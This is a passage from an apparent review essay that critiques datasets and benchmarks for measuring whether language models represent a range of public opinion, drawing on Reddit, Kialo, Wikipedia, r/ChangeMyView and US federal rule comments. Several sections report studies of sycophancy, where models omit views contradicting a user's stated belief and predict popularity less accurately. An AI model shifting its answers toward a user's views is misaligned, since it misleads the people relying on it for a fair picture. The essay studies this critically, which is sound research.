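| D. People who ignore politics will tick any box. | 60 | The votes would be less informed. |
| E. Forcing people is wrong. Make election day a holiday instead. | 25 | People have a right not to vote. Election day should be a holiday. |
| F. Staying at home is how I protest. | −12 | Not voting is a form of protest. |

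The first step splits each comment into atomic opinions. Otherwise, comment A would count as a single view about parties and fines, and a model that mentioned only one would be hard to score. Splitting also requires some interpretation, because an opinion like "Forcing people is wrong" makes sense only alongside the thread's title.

The next step groups opinions that mean the same thing. A reviewer describes the algorithm as online clustering, which takes items one at a time and either adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. The opinions from A and C clearly belong together. F is harder to place, because someone who stays at home in protest presumably thinks people have a right to do so, but protest is a different reason from B's. Suppose the algorithm puts F with B and E.

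PluralEval then writes a short summary of each group and uses these summaries as the viewpoints in the reference set. The summary for B, E and F might be "People have a right not to vote", which would leave the idea of protest out of the reference set.

Finally, each viewpoint gets a popularity score equal to the sum of its atomic opinions' scores. Each atomic opinion gets the full vote score of the comment it came from.

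| Viewpoint | Comments | Summed votes |
|---|---|---|
| Parties would have to appeal to more people | A, C | 150 |
| Any fine should be small | A | 120 |
| The votes would be less informed | D | 60 |
| People have a right not to vote | B, E, F | 58 |
| Election day should be a holiday | E | 25 |

### What the summed votes measure

Summing votes this way has some odd effects in the example. Only one person mentioned the size of the fine, perhaps as an afterthought, yet that viewpoint comes second because it is credited with all 120 of A's votes. The right not to vote has three supporters and comes fourth. It would have come third, with 70 votes, if F had never commented, so F's support lowered its rank.

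The comments' scores total 268, but the viewpoints' scores total 413 because A and E each count twice. Dividing each comment's score equally between its opinions would remove the double counting and leave the small fine tied with uninformed voting at 60.

When a reviewer asked whether they normalise the sums, Mundada and colleagues replied that they don't need to, because they only compare viewpoints within the same thread. That deals with the difference between busy and quiet threads, but a comment with several opinions still counts several times within its thread. The sum is also the same whether 100 readers each upvoted one comment or 20 readers each upvoted five comments making the same point. And an upvote might reward a good joke or a useful link; Wu and Bodhwani note that engagement in general isn't necessarily endorsement.

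The summed votes are therefore a rough measure of how well a viewpoint was received in its thread, even if readers voted independently. They are more reliable for comparing two viewpoints when the totals are far apart and the viewpoints come from different comments.

### Scoring a model's list

In the coverage test, the model is asked to list a specified number of opinions on the question. A language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) then decides whether the list expresses each viewpoint in the reference set. Coverage, validity and F1 are calculated from these matches.

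Suppose that a model gives five opinions on compulsory voting:

- Parties would have to court the whole electorate.
- People should be free to abstain.
- Uninformed people would cast careless votes.
- Governments should make it easier to register instead.
- Voting is a civic duty, like serving on a jury.

The first three items match viewpoints from the thread. The fourth, easier registration, resembles the proposal for a holiday because both would raise turnout without compulsion, but they are different policies. A strict judge finds three matches, so coverage and validity are both 0.60. A lenient judge also accepts the fourth item, which raises both scores to 0.80. The fifth item, civic duty, lowers validity because nobody in the thread mentioned it, even though it is an ordinary argument for compulsory voting that a longer thread would probably have included.

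The length of the list also limits the scores. If the model has to give ten opinions and each matches at most one viewpoint, validity can't exceed 0.50 for a thread with five viewpoints, and coverage can't exceed 0.50 for a thread with 20. Absolute scores are therefore hard to compare between long and short threads. Comparing two prompts on the same thread avoids this problem, as long as the required number of opinions is the same for both.

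One reviewer thought the researchers had pooled several separate replies, and objected that a real user sees only one. Mundada and colleagues explained that they query the model once, with a request such as "please give me 10 potential opinions for situation X". They had in mind a user who asks what other people might think, for example to find out whether their own behaviour was appropriate. This answers the objection about pooling, but it means the score covers only opinions given on request. A model that can list ten opinions when asked to might still give only one in reply to "Should voting be compulsory?", which is how many people will ask. The researchers left replies to ordinary questions for future work.

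### What happens when the user states a belief

In the first experiment, Mundada and colleagues compared the lists that models gave with and without a statement of the user's belief in the prompt. They calculated the change in coverage of the reference set for each model and community, to separate the effect of the belief from baseline differences in coverage between models. Models covered systematically less of the set when the prompt stated the user's belief, and they disproportionately left out views that contradicted it.

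The invented thread shows why the direction matters. Suppose the user adds "I think compulsory voting is wrong", and the model replaces its points about parties and civic duty with a proposal for a holiday and a warning about the cost of enforcement. The new list still matches three of the five viewpoints, so overall coverage stays at 0.60. But the neutral list included one of the two viewpoints that favour or accept compulsory voting, and the new list includes neither, which a single coverage score doesn't show.

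This is a better test of sycophancy in one respect than comparing a model's verdict with the top comment on AITA, as Cheng and colleagues did, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer or even the majority's. The thread, question and reference set stay the same, so a systematic change in coverage must come from the added belief. Many weaknesses of the reference set also affect both conditions, so they partly cancel.

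The explanation for the effect is less certain. Mundada and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to preference alignment, the stage of training based on people's choices between answers. That is plausible, since people may well prefer answers that agree with them. A reviewer suggested the natural test, which is to compare open models before and after this stage. The researchers agreed that the comparison was important but left it for future work. Their results therefore show that models trained this way are sycophantic, but not how much preference alignment adds to the sycophancy.

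### Guessing which views are popular

The other two experiments test whether a model can estimate how much support each view has. In the ranking experiment, the model orders a thread's viewpoint summaries by predicted Reddit upvotes, and the researchers check its predictions against the real votes. One reviewer was puzzled that they used a model's predictions when they already had those votes. Mundada and colleagues had in mind a user who knows the main opinions on a topic and wants to know which is more widely accepted. The same reviewer summarized the result as an inability to rank opinions accurately by popularity.

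Some of the errors may be reasonable because of how the votes are summed. A model that ranked "any fine should be small" near the bottom would score lower on the invented thread, although its ranking would probably reflect how many people care about that opinion. Publishing human guesses on the same task would help show how well anyone could do.

In the pairwise experiment, the model has to pick the more popular of two viewpoints, one the most popular in the thread and the other a random viewpoint with fewer votes. A reviewer asked what happens when one has 301 votes and the other 300. The design allows such pairs, but the average gaps were much larger, at 64.7 votes for r/AskEconomics, 101.2 for AITA and 144.3 for r/AskPolitics. There could still be many close pairs, because a few very large gaps would be enough to raise the averages.

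Mundada and colleagues therefore ran an extra check on AITA with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They paired viewpoints at random, so the most popular one was no longer in every pair, and required a gap of at least ten votes between the two. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular viewpoint 77.4% of the time. When the prompt included a user's belief, its accuracy fell to 71.2%.

Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost a bit less than a quarter of its advantage over chance. This is a moderate effect, and its direction is more certain than its size because the researchers' reply doesn't include the number of pairs. With 500 separate pairs in each condition, the drop would be about 2.2 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. With 200 pairs, it would be 1.4 times, which could easily be chance. Using the same pairs in both conditions would make the comparison more sensitive.

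The drop is notable because the model's task was to predict votes, and the user's opinion should have little bearing on how strangers voted. Shifting towards the user could be rational if users were a random sample of the community, because one user's belief would then be weak evidence of what the community thinks, and using it would improve forecasts on average. Here, however, the researchers supplied the beliefs, and accuracy fell.

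None of this shows whether a model captures the actual balance of opinion, because the order of two viewpoints is the same whether they have 150 and 145 votes or 150 and 5. The reviewer who objected that coverage ignores prevalence also suggested using actual percentages, but Mundada and colleagues left recovering exact proportions to future work. Summed votes would be an awkward basis for those proportions because F's view about protest, if it had formed its own group, would have had a negative share.

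### Checking the groups and the matches

Two of the steps, the grouping and the matching, depend on judgments about meaning. Reviewers questioned both.

One reviewer worried that near-duplicate groups, such as "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms", might count as distinct viewpoints. Splitting a view in this way lowers a model's coverage if the model missed the view, as with the buses in the car-free streets example, and raises it if the model included the view. If the algorithm had listed "people have a right not to vote" and "nobody should have to vote" as separate viewpoints in the invented thread, the model's item about abstaining would match both, and coverage would rise from 3/5 (0.60) to 4/6 (0.67).

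Mundada and colleagues replied that they had asked human annotators to compare the new method's groups with those from a leading method that also uses a language model. The annotators looked for distinct viewpoints rather than paraphrases, and preferred the new method 65.5% of the time. This is fair evidence that it is the better of the two, but it doesn't show how many near-duplicates remain, because people can prefer one flawed set of groups to another. The reviewer's example also suggests that people would sometimes disagree about the right answer, since leaving a wedding early might be morally fine and still break a social norm.

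The same reviewer asked how reliably the judge matches a model's answer to a viewpoint. Two annotators then checked 100 of the judge's decisions, balanced between matches and non-matches, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds because a judge answering at random on a balanced sample would agree about half the time.

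In most of the disagreements, the judge wrongly matched opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different, like the holiday and easier registration. If it did this in 16 of the 20 disagreements, and 50 of its 100 decisions were matches, then about a third of its matches were wrong and the absolute coverage scores would be considerably too high.

Mundada and colleagues argue that their comparisons still hold because the judge is lenient towards every model. That is right if it is equally lenient each time. Let $C$ be the true coverage and $f$ the share of missing viewpoints that the judge wrongly counts as present. Then

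$$C_{\text{measured}} = C + f(1 - C)$$

With $f = 0.25$, a true fall in coverage from 0.60 to 0.40 would appear as a fall from 0.70 to 0.55. Uniform leniency therefore makes a real drop look smaller but can't create a false one. This supports the finding about stated beliefs, because that finding rests on comparing each model with itself.

Comparisons between models are more vulnerable because $f$ could differ between models. A model that writes broad statements such as "some people worry about fairness" gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match than one that makes specific points, and a hundred pairs are too few to estimate $f$ for each model. The judge may also do worse on opinions it has rarely encountered, which are often the most important ones for a test of pluralism to detect. Wu and Bodhwani recommend particular care in checking automated judges on unfamiliar perspectives.

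### Reddit's skew and the missing human test

A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are skewed demographically and ideologically, with many more men than women, and asked Mundada and colleagues to explain how this affects their results. They shared the concern, replied that earlier datasets for answering questions, detecting emotions and generating dialogue had also relied on Reddit, and promised to describe their results as specific to the platform.

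In WildSCOPE, the researchers judge a model against opinions written by Reddit users, so a view those users rarely express may be missing from the standard. A model that offers a missing view loses validity. A skewed set of writers matters less in a dataset that teaches a program to recognise anger in a sentence. PluralEval would also work on other sources of free text, as the researchers noted, but that doesn't correct the skew in this dataset.

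The remaining objection was that nobody had shown that people find answers with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that precision, recall and F1 are standard measures, and that they had validated the new part of the method, the automatic construction of the reference set. They also said that annotators could judge coverage only if they knew every viewpoint in the crowd, which is hard to arrange.

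The first reply doesn't settle much, because a standard formula can still give a misleading score if the reference set or the matches are poor. A smaller test would avoid most of the practical difficulty. Annotators could read a thread's list of viewpoints and then choose which of two answers represents it better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their automated benchmark with human judgments from a study of 1,208 US participants and found that it reproduced them closely. The area chair who oversaw PluralEval's reviews recommended it for publication but, after reading the researchers' replies, still asked for a small human study of this kind.

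## Collecting policy views from debate sites and government consultations

PluralEval needs several error-prone steps to turn Reddit threads, such as those on politics and economics in WildSCOPE, into lists of opinions. Some sources need less processing. On Kialo, a moderated debate site, users write short claims for or against a stated position. In a US government consultation, people comment on the text of a proposed rule, so researchers can link comments to particular clauses.

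### PERSPECTRA's expanded arguments

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, combined Kialo with Reddit to get Kialo's clear structure without its terse style. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics, 373 for and 389 against. One opinion against a right to basic healthcare in the US is that it could lead to a shortage of doctors. The topics also include whether Marvel's universe is better than DC's, so only some concern policy.

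For each topic, the researchers retrieved the 20 most relevant Reddit threads and up to 100 of the highest-scoring comments from each. A program then picked the five comments closest in meaning to each opinion. The researchers gave GPT-4o the topic, the opinion and one comment at a time, and asked it to expand the opinion in three or four sentences, imitate the comment's style and ignore the comment if it was irrelevant. The resulting 3,810 arguments average 98 words, compared with 14 for the original opinions.

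Because the researchers know which opinion each argument came from, they can build tests without more human labelling. They made 500 examples for each of three tasks and tried them on 12 models and on people.

| Task | Most accurate model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage made of several arguments | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) | 44.0% |
| Match an argument to its original opinion | 85.4% (DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 90.6% |
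| Decide whether most arguments in a passage are for or against | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 85.6% |

When models miscounted opinions, they mostly split one into several. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high. When matching, they usually chose the right side of the debate but confused similar opinions on that side. In the third task, every model failed on 34 passages, and 20 of these contained arguments that concede a point before rejecting it. All three tasks test how well a model reads opinions, not whether it offers a range of them to someone who asks about healthcare.

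The low human score for counting suggests a problem with the answer key. People's answers were off by 1.01 opinions on average, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94, although Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin. The key assumes that each argument contains exactly one opinion, regardless of what GPT-4o added. One argument about trophy hunting mentions money for conservation and money for local communities, which are separate opinions on the list. Readers who count both are marked wrong even though they understood the text.

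Although GPT-4o wrote most of the words in these arguments, the original claims mostly survive. Annotators who checked 100 arguments rated their fidelity to the opinion 4.92 out of 5 on average. The Reddit material is less reliable. The annotators rated the retrieved comments only 3.31 for relevance to the topic. The prompt also presented each comment to GPT-4o as supporting the opinion, but a search by meaning can't establish that a comment does so.

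In one argument from a published passage about schools and mental health, a parent blames the pressure to conform and describes moving a bullied daughter to online school. Another argument is that the school itself often isn't the root cause, and it also includes bullying and a move to online school. GPT-4o seems to have used the same story, or a very similar one, to support two conflicting opinions. If a Reddit user did write about their daughter, the dataset doesn't show which opinion they held, if either. PERSPECTRA therefore contains 762 human opinions and 3,810 ways a model might express them. Every opinion also gets exactly five arguments, so the dataset doesn't show how common each opinion is.

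### Opposing prompts from Wikipedia

For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) looked for disagreement in English Wikipedia. They collected sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals" and used Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to filter out issues of little relevance to society. Gemma then wrote a pair of prompts from each remaining section, one for each side. One pair has the model being tested explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and then why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. The dataset contains 114,745 pairs, about a quarter of them on politics.

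An LLM judge scores how closely a model's two replies agree, from 0 for opposite positions to 100 for the same position. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4.1 scored 23, and a version of GLM-4.5 with no alignment training scored 7. Gupta and colleagues treat a high score as good alignment. Under steerable pluralism, a high score could be a fault, because a model that faithfully argues either side on request would score close to 0.

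A model earns 100 for refusing both prompts in a pair and 50 for refusing one, so it can gain points without expressing any view. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 69, refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in 30%. Gupta and colleagues emphasise this trade-off, but refusals can't explain most of the difference between Claude and GPT models. Haiku still averages about 71 on the pairs where it refused neither prompt.

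Wikipedia covers far more issues than Kialo but reports people's views less directly. Its editors summarise published criticism, and Gemma turns the summary into two positions. A section about criticism may give only the critics' views, in which case Gemma has to generate the defence itself.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

Users of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. A delta is more specific than an upvote because it shows that a particular person found a particular argument convincing.

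*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied 10,181 posts from 2013 to 2015. GPT-4o-mini selected posts on social, moral or political issues and rated each comment for 19 values, such as achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The study covered only exchanges between the poster and one commenter, and measured the distance between their values wherever both had expressed a value.

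In a sample of 135 posts, distance at the first reply had no clear relationship with deltas. By the end of the exchange, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 32% lower odds of a delta. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters come to emphasise what the poster cares about. But being persuaded could also cause the poster to move closer to the commenter. The final measurement covers all the comments in the exchange, which would include the one awarding the delta, and a poster who has just conceded may well repeat the commenter's values. Exchanges with deltas were also longer (3.8 comments on average, against 2.6), and the analysis doesn't control for length.

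### How DOCKET links comments to rules

US federal agencies write detailed regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to respond to significant comments before it issues the final rule. This gives commenters a reason to be specific that most Reddit users don't have.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules. About 72% of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, and the researchers haven't yet linked these to rules. Most of the analysis uses about 8.3 million comments with readable text from Regulations.gov, the government's main site for comments.

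They chose 44 of roughly 445 agencies for three reasons. Some have similar responsibilities, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service, so researchers can compare how they behave. Some have well-documented institutional cultures, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Others deal with different groups of people, such as scientists or farmers. The selection is broad but doesn't quite match the plan. The National Science Foundation, their example of an agency that deals with scientists, contributes no comments, and the Federal Trade Commission, another of their examples, is missing from the published list.

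The processing has four main steps:

- **Provisions.** GPT-5-mini splits each rule into single obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions. A proposal to close part of an Alaskan river yields four provisions, including a ban on entry and an exception for authorised people.
- **Duplicates.** An algorithm called MinHash groups comments that share most of their wording, and only one comment from each group goes forward.
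- **Claims.** Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, splits that comment into separate claims, 13.6 million in all. A letter from the American Civil Liberties Union about government records on employees became five. One was that the proposal could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records.
- **Links.** A search by meaning proposes claims for each provision, a small trained model discards unlikely pairs, and GPT-5-mini decides on the rest.

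Initially, the judge in the last step often marked comments arguing against a position as not addressing it. After the researchers explicitly instructed it to count opposing comments too, its agreement with a hand-checked set rose from 67% to 96%. This correction was essential for a dataset about disagreement because the errors mainly affected dissenting comments.

The hand-checked set comes from *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* (Handan-Nader, 2022), which studied an FCC proceeding in which the agency cited individual comments. The linking is probably less reliable elsewhere. The small trained model had an F1 of 0.69 overall but below 0.1 for six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, which has the most comments of any agency on Regulations.gov. However, each of these six had at most 25 true matches to test the model on. There also seem to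 be too many links. Each claim is supposed to address one provision, but the 43,371 claims used in the benchmark have 223,535 links, about five each.

The main text mentions human checks of 50 labels for each of 11 steps, but the appendix describes only ten or fewer per step, checked by one person who could see the model's answer. That person accepted 97 of the 102 labels they could decide on.

Spangher and colleagues also report that agencies adopt commenters' wording in 11% of the sampled cases where they modify a provision and 26% of those where they add one. However, shared wording doesn't always mean that a comment influenced the rule. In one of their strongest examples, a commenter noted that a restricted airspace would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule set a limit of 36 days, but the commenter could easily have taken that number from the agency.

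### What DOCKETBench measures

The benchmark, DOCKETBench, uses 558 rulemakings, each with 5 to 100 provisions and at least three linked claims. A model receives the provisions and predicts the claims commenters will make. GPT-4o-mini then compares each predicted claim with the three closest human claims and labels each pair as the same, related, different or opposing, and only "same" counts as a match.

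The researchers also asked each model to write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, including a labor union, a law firm and an individual, and pooled the results. The table gives percentages for four of the five models.

| Model | Validity | Coverage | Validity with personas | Coverage with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6 | 40.4 | 19.8 | 58.7 |
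| GPT-5 | 18.1 | 37.8 | 20.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 45.6 |

The first column shows the main finding, that 18% to 30% of model feedback matched human comments. Most of the other model claims were on the same topic as a human claim but made a different point. Some of these might be useful points that no commenter raised. Individual commenters also make points that nobody else makes. The results don't include a validity score for one person's claims against everyone else's, so it is hard to tell how poor 18% to 30% is.

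Spangher and colleagues attribute the higher coverage with personas mostly to the number of claims, since four of the five models wrote three to six times as many. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote about half as many claims with personas as without, but its coverage still rose by 12 percentage points, so the personas seem to have added variety in at least one model.

Models and people differ more clearly in the kinds of claims they make. GPT-5-mini recommended modifying the proposal in 86% of its claims and opposed it in 5%, compared with 44% and 30% for people. Procedural arguments made up 60% of its claims and 16% of people's, while arguments from experience made up 0.8% of its claims and 5.8% of people's. Models also commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a rulemaking, compared with 46% for people. The task probably encourages some of this wider coverage, because a model given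 a numbered list of provisions is likely to work through it, while a resident who is angry about one clause has no reason to comment on the rest.

### Whose side the models take

To see whose side a model takes, Spangher and colleagues looked only at pairs labelled "same" or "opposing" and calculated

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}$$

for each group of human commenters. Without personas, four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, by up to 68%. These are public bodies that submitted comments, not the agency proposing the rule. GPT-5 agreed most with industry. Four of the five agreed least with labor unions, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest figure, 26%.

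The paper's abstract overstates what these figures cover by describing them as shares of each group's claims. Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims made a point that the judge could label as agreeing or disagreeing with a human one. The lead for government is also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini's 68% has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 78%, which overlaps with the interval for industry. The low figure for unions is more consistent, falling below the figure for industry in every run.

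Within each rulemaking, union claims, like those of every other group, appear among the matches about as often as chance would predict. But model outputs disagree with union claims more than with other groups' claims, and subject matter explains about half of this difference. Three quarters of union claims concern safety, a subject on which the outputs tend to disagree with commenters of all kinds.

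Human claims from other rulemakings by the same agency also agreed with union claims less often (14% of the time) than with other groups' claims (23% to 36%). The main text says that models disagree with unions more than people do, but the appendix concludes that they don't. The appendix's conclusion is safer because the only direct comparison within rulemakings had just six union pairs.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge adds further uncertainty about the size of the gap, though the ranking is fairly solid. Four other judges confirmed only 18% to 33% of its "opposing" labels and changed most of the rest to "related". When two of them relabelled every pair, unions still came last, but by anything from 7 to 51 percentage points.

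Personas changed the models' stance more than the claims they made. Prompting a model to write as a union made it barely more likely to reproduce claims that real unions had made. But GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51% when it wrote as an individual. Each persona was a single prompt, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate prompting might work better.

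### Who comments on federal rules

Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments that Spangher and colleagues sorted by type of commenter. Advocacy groups wrote 287,000, industry 164,000 and labor unions about 5,500.

These totals make the process look more popular than it is. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that businesses and other regulated parties often dominate the comments that engage with the substance of a proposal. Many rules receive no comments from individuals or from groups that represent the public. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, studied over 260,000 comments on rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, and found that wealthier organisations participated more and had more influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied about 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters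 influenced final rules and others did not.

Spangher and colleagues dispute the belief that low-quality comments overwhelm the process, and report that about 30% of comments have technical content. That can't be the share of all comments, because they also find that individuals wrote 93% of the total and that fewer than one in ten of those comments are technical. Even if all the remaining comments were technical, the overall share would be only about 16%. The 30% may be an average across agencies. The comments do contain expertise, but it is concentrated among organisations.

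### Campaign letters and fake comments

Advocacy groups and companies often give supporters a letter to submit. In 2017, the Department of the Interior received about 98,000 copies of one letter during a review of national monuments. In the Regulations.gov data, 424 letters have at least 1,000 copies each, and together they make up a fifth of all comments.

DOCKET counts each group of copies once. This is sensible for listing views, since extra copies add no new arguments, but it removes most evidence of how many people supported each letter. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a longer study of participation in rulemaking, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord finds that most civic participation comes from pressure campaigns by advocacy groups. Removing the copies therefore excludes much of what ordinary people contributed.

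Keeping every copy would be worse if many signatures were false. In 2017, the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that the New York Attorney General found nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for 8.5 million of the fake comments. It paid marketing firms to find supporters, and these firms copied people's names without permission. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud.

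The opening of the Attorney General's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, describes a comment in favour of repeal submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. There was also fraud on the other side, where a college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. A raw count of comments in this proceeding would therefore mostly measure the effort of a few organisers.

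The FCC's case was extreme but not unique. The Wall Street Journal surveyed people whose names were on comments to several agencies, including the Department of Labor. Of the 19,000 who replied, 41% said they had never submitted the comment, according to Brookings' *Net neutrality debate exposes weaknesses of public comment system*. The survey covered selected controversial rules, so we can't use it to estimate the rate of fraud in consultations generally.

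Grouping duplicates removes the crudest fakes but works less well if the sender varies the text. A letter with five sentences, each in four possible wordings, has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, and if two versions share too few phrases, MinHash treats them as independent comments. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to detect comments written by language models. For recent rulemakings, DOCKETBench may therefore sometimes compare a model's claims with claims that another model wrote.

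How much harm fake comments do depends on the kind of pluralism a dataset aims for. A fake comment can express an opinion that many people hold; some people did support repealing net neutrality, for example. It distorts a list of views only if it adds one that no real person holds, but it always distorts a count of how many people support each view.

### Breadth, expertise and authenticity

The four sources have different strengths.

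| Source | Breadth | Expertise | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRA | 100 topics, about eight opinions each | Not required | Human claims inside text mostly written by a model |
| VAL-Bench | 114,745 issues, two sides each | Editors' summaries of published criticism | A model wrote both sides |
| r/ChangeMyView | Whatever users choose to post | Varies by user | Users' own words, with some changes of mind marked |
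| DOCKET | Subjects that federal agencies regulate | High among organisations, lower among individuals | Many original comments, but also shared letters and false names |

For the question about car-free streets, Kialo could supply an organised list of arguments for and against, and r/ChangeMyView might show which of them persuaded a sceptical driver. A city consultation modelled on the federal process would be the best place to find a delivery company explaining why a ban before 10 a.m. would leave shops without fresh food. It would also be the easiest of the three to flood with letters attributed to the company's customers, so a researcher would have to check whether those people exist.

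## Who takes part in online discussions, and how voting and filtering change the sample

Campaign letters can overwhelm a federal consultation in a few weeks, while the sample on Reddit changes more gradually. Many people never use the site, most users rarely comment, moderators remove some of what users write, and votes affect which comments a researcher keeps.

### Who uses Reddit

In the Pew Research Center report *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, Gottfried and Park (2025) found that 26% of US adults used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. About 40% of college graduates used it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats were also more likely to use it than women, older adults and Republicans. Graduates are about a third of US adults, so at these rates they make up about half of Reddit's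 adult users in the US.

Even the overall share of Americans who use Reddit is uncertain. In Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit*, a survey from the summer of 2025, 45% of adults said they used the site. That is 19 points above Pew's figure, and Verasight reports a margin of error of only 3.1 points. The methods might explain some of the gap. Verasight recruits part of its panel online, while Pew mails invitations to random addresses, and nearly half of Pew's respondents answered on paper. People who are easy to recruit online may well use more websites. Neither survey tests this explanation, and the margin of error doesn't rule it out, because it covers only random sampling error and not bias in who joins a panel.

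These surveys also cover only Americans. Reddit reported that slightly more than half of its daily users in the last quarter of 2024 were outside the US. Datasets that keep only English comments lose some of those users and mix the rest with Americans, usually without recording which users are American.

### Who writes the comments

Not everyone who uses a site posts on it. Tomasik and Shearer (2026), in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*, report that 26% of US adults had publicly posted, shared or commented about news in the past week, while 45% had liked or saved a post about news and 56% had chatted about news or shared it privately. Public threads therefore don't include the opinions that people express only to friends. Morning Consult, a polling firm, similarly found that 57% of US social media users use social media for entertainment at least once a day, while 33% post that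 often.

A small group also tends to write most of the text. McClain, Widjaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, found that the most active quarter of American users wrote 97% of all tweets by American users. Reddit works differently, so its figure may differ too, but the problem for a dataset is the same. Suppose that ten people write six comments each about car-free streets and 40 others write one each. The thread has 100 comments from 50 people. If each person's comments all express the same opinion, the share of comments in favour is only about as precise as a sample of

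$$\frac{(\text{total comments})^2}{\text{sum of squared comments per person}} = \frac{100^2}{10 \times 6^2 + 40 \times 1^2} = 25$$

people who commented once. Counting only direct replies to the post, as Lourie and colleagues did for *Scruples*, removes most of this repetition within a thread. The same enthusiasts can still turn up in hundreds of threads. Researchers can measure that and correct for it, because each comment's record includes an account name.

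Nearly four in ten US adults belong to an online community (Anderson, 2026, *Online Community and Connection in America*), but about a third of US adults have left one (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). The most common reason was loss of interest, which needn't bias a dataset about policy. Arguments, politics and harassment also played a role, according to a news report on the same survey (*A third of U.S. adults have left an online community*, 2026). Someone who leaves after a political argument is missing from that community's later threads, and people on the losing side of its arguments may have more reason to leave.

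### How values differ between communities

The choice of subreddit can change the sample more than the choice of platform. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared 11,616 subreddits using posts and comments from January to August 2022. They trained one classifier to detect which of ten values a text concerns, such as tradition or security, and another to predict whether the text is for or against that value. They averaged the results for each subreddit. Subreddits for vegans and for abolishing the monarchy were very negative about conformity, and subreddits for conservative US states expressed more traditional values.

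These results are plausible, but the classifiers are rough. When three annotators ranked texts by how strongly they related to a value, the classifier's rankings correlated at 0.51 with the annotators' average, while the annotators' rankings correlated at 0.63 with one another. Borenstein and colleagues also dropped anything with fewer than ten upvotes. This cutoff can exclude views that are unpopular within a community, such as a vegan's defense of conformity that gets three upvotes, so the measured differences between communities may be larger than the differences between their members.

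The boundaries between communities are also unclear. Prinster, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Community Archetypes*, cite evidence that most users feel a sense of community across several subreddits. A cyclist might argue for car-free streets in a cycling subreddit and ask about bus times in the city's general one. A researcher who samples both subreddits gets comments from overlapping groups of people.

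### What moderators remove and machines add

Moderators remove a lot of abuse and spam, but they also remove opinions. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months, and looked for the kinds of comment that most of these subreddits don't tolerate. These included racist abuse, personal attacks, and views about Donald Trump that clashed with the community's own. Removing such views can take one side of a policy debate out of a thread, and a researcher who sees only "removed" markers can't tell which side it was. Users also delete their own comments, and those who regret an unpopular remark may do so most often.

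AI wrote some of the remaining text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on posts from three sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from about 2% to 39% on Quora, a question-and-answer site, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT, so they are probably mostly false positives, and the real increase on Reddit may have been only about one percentage point. These figures are two years old and models now write more convincingly, so they are a weak guide to the present share.

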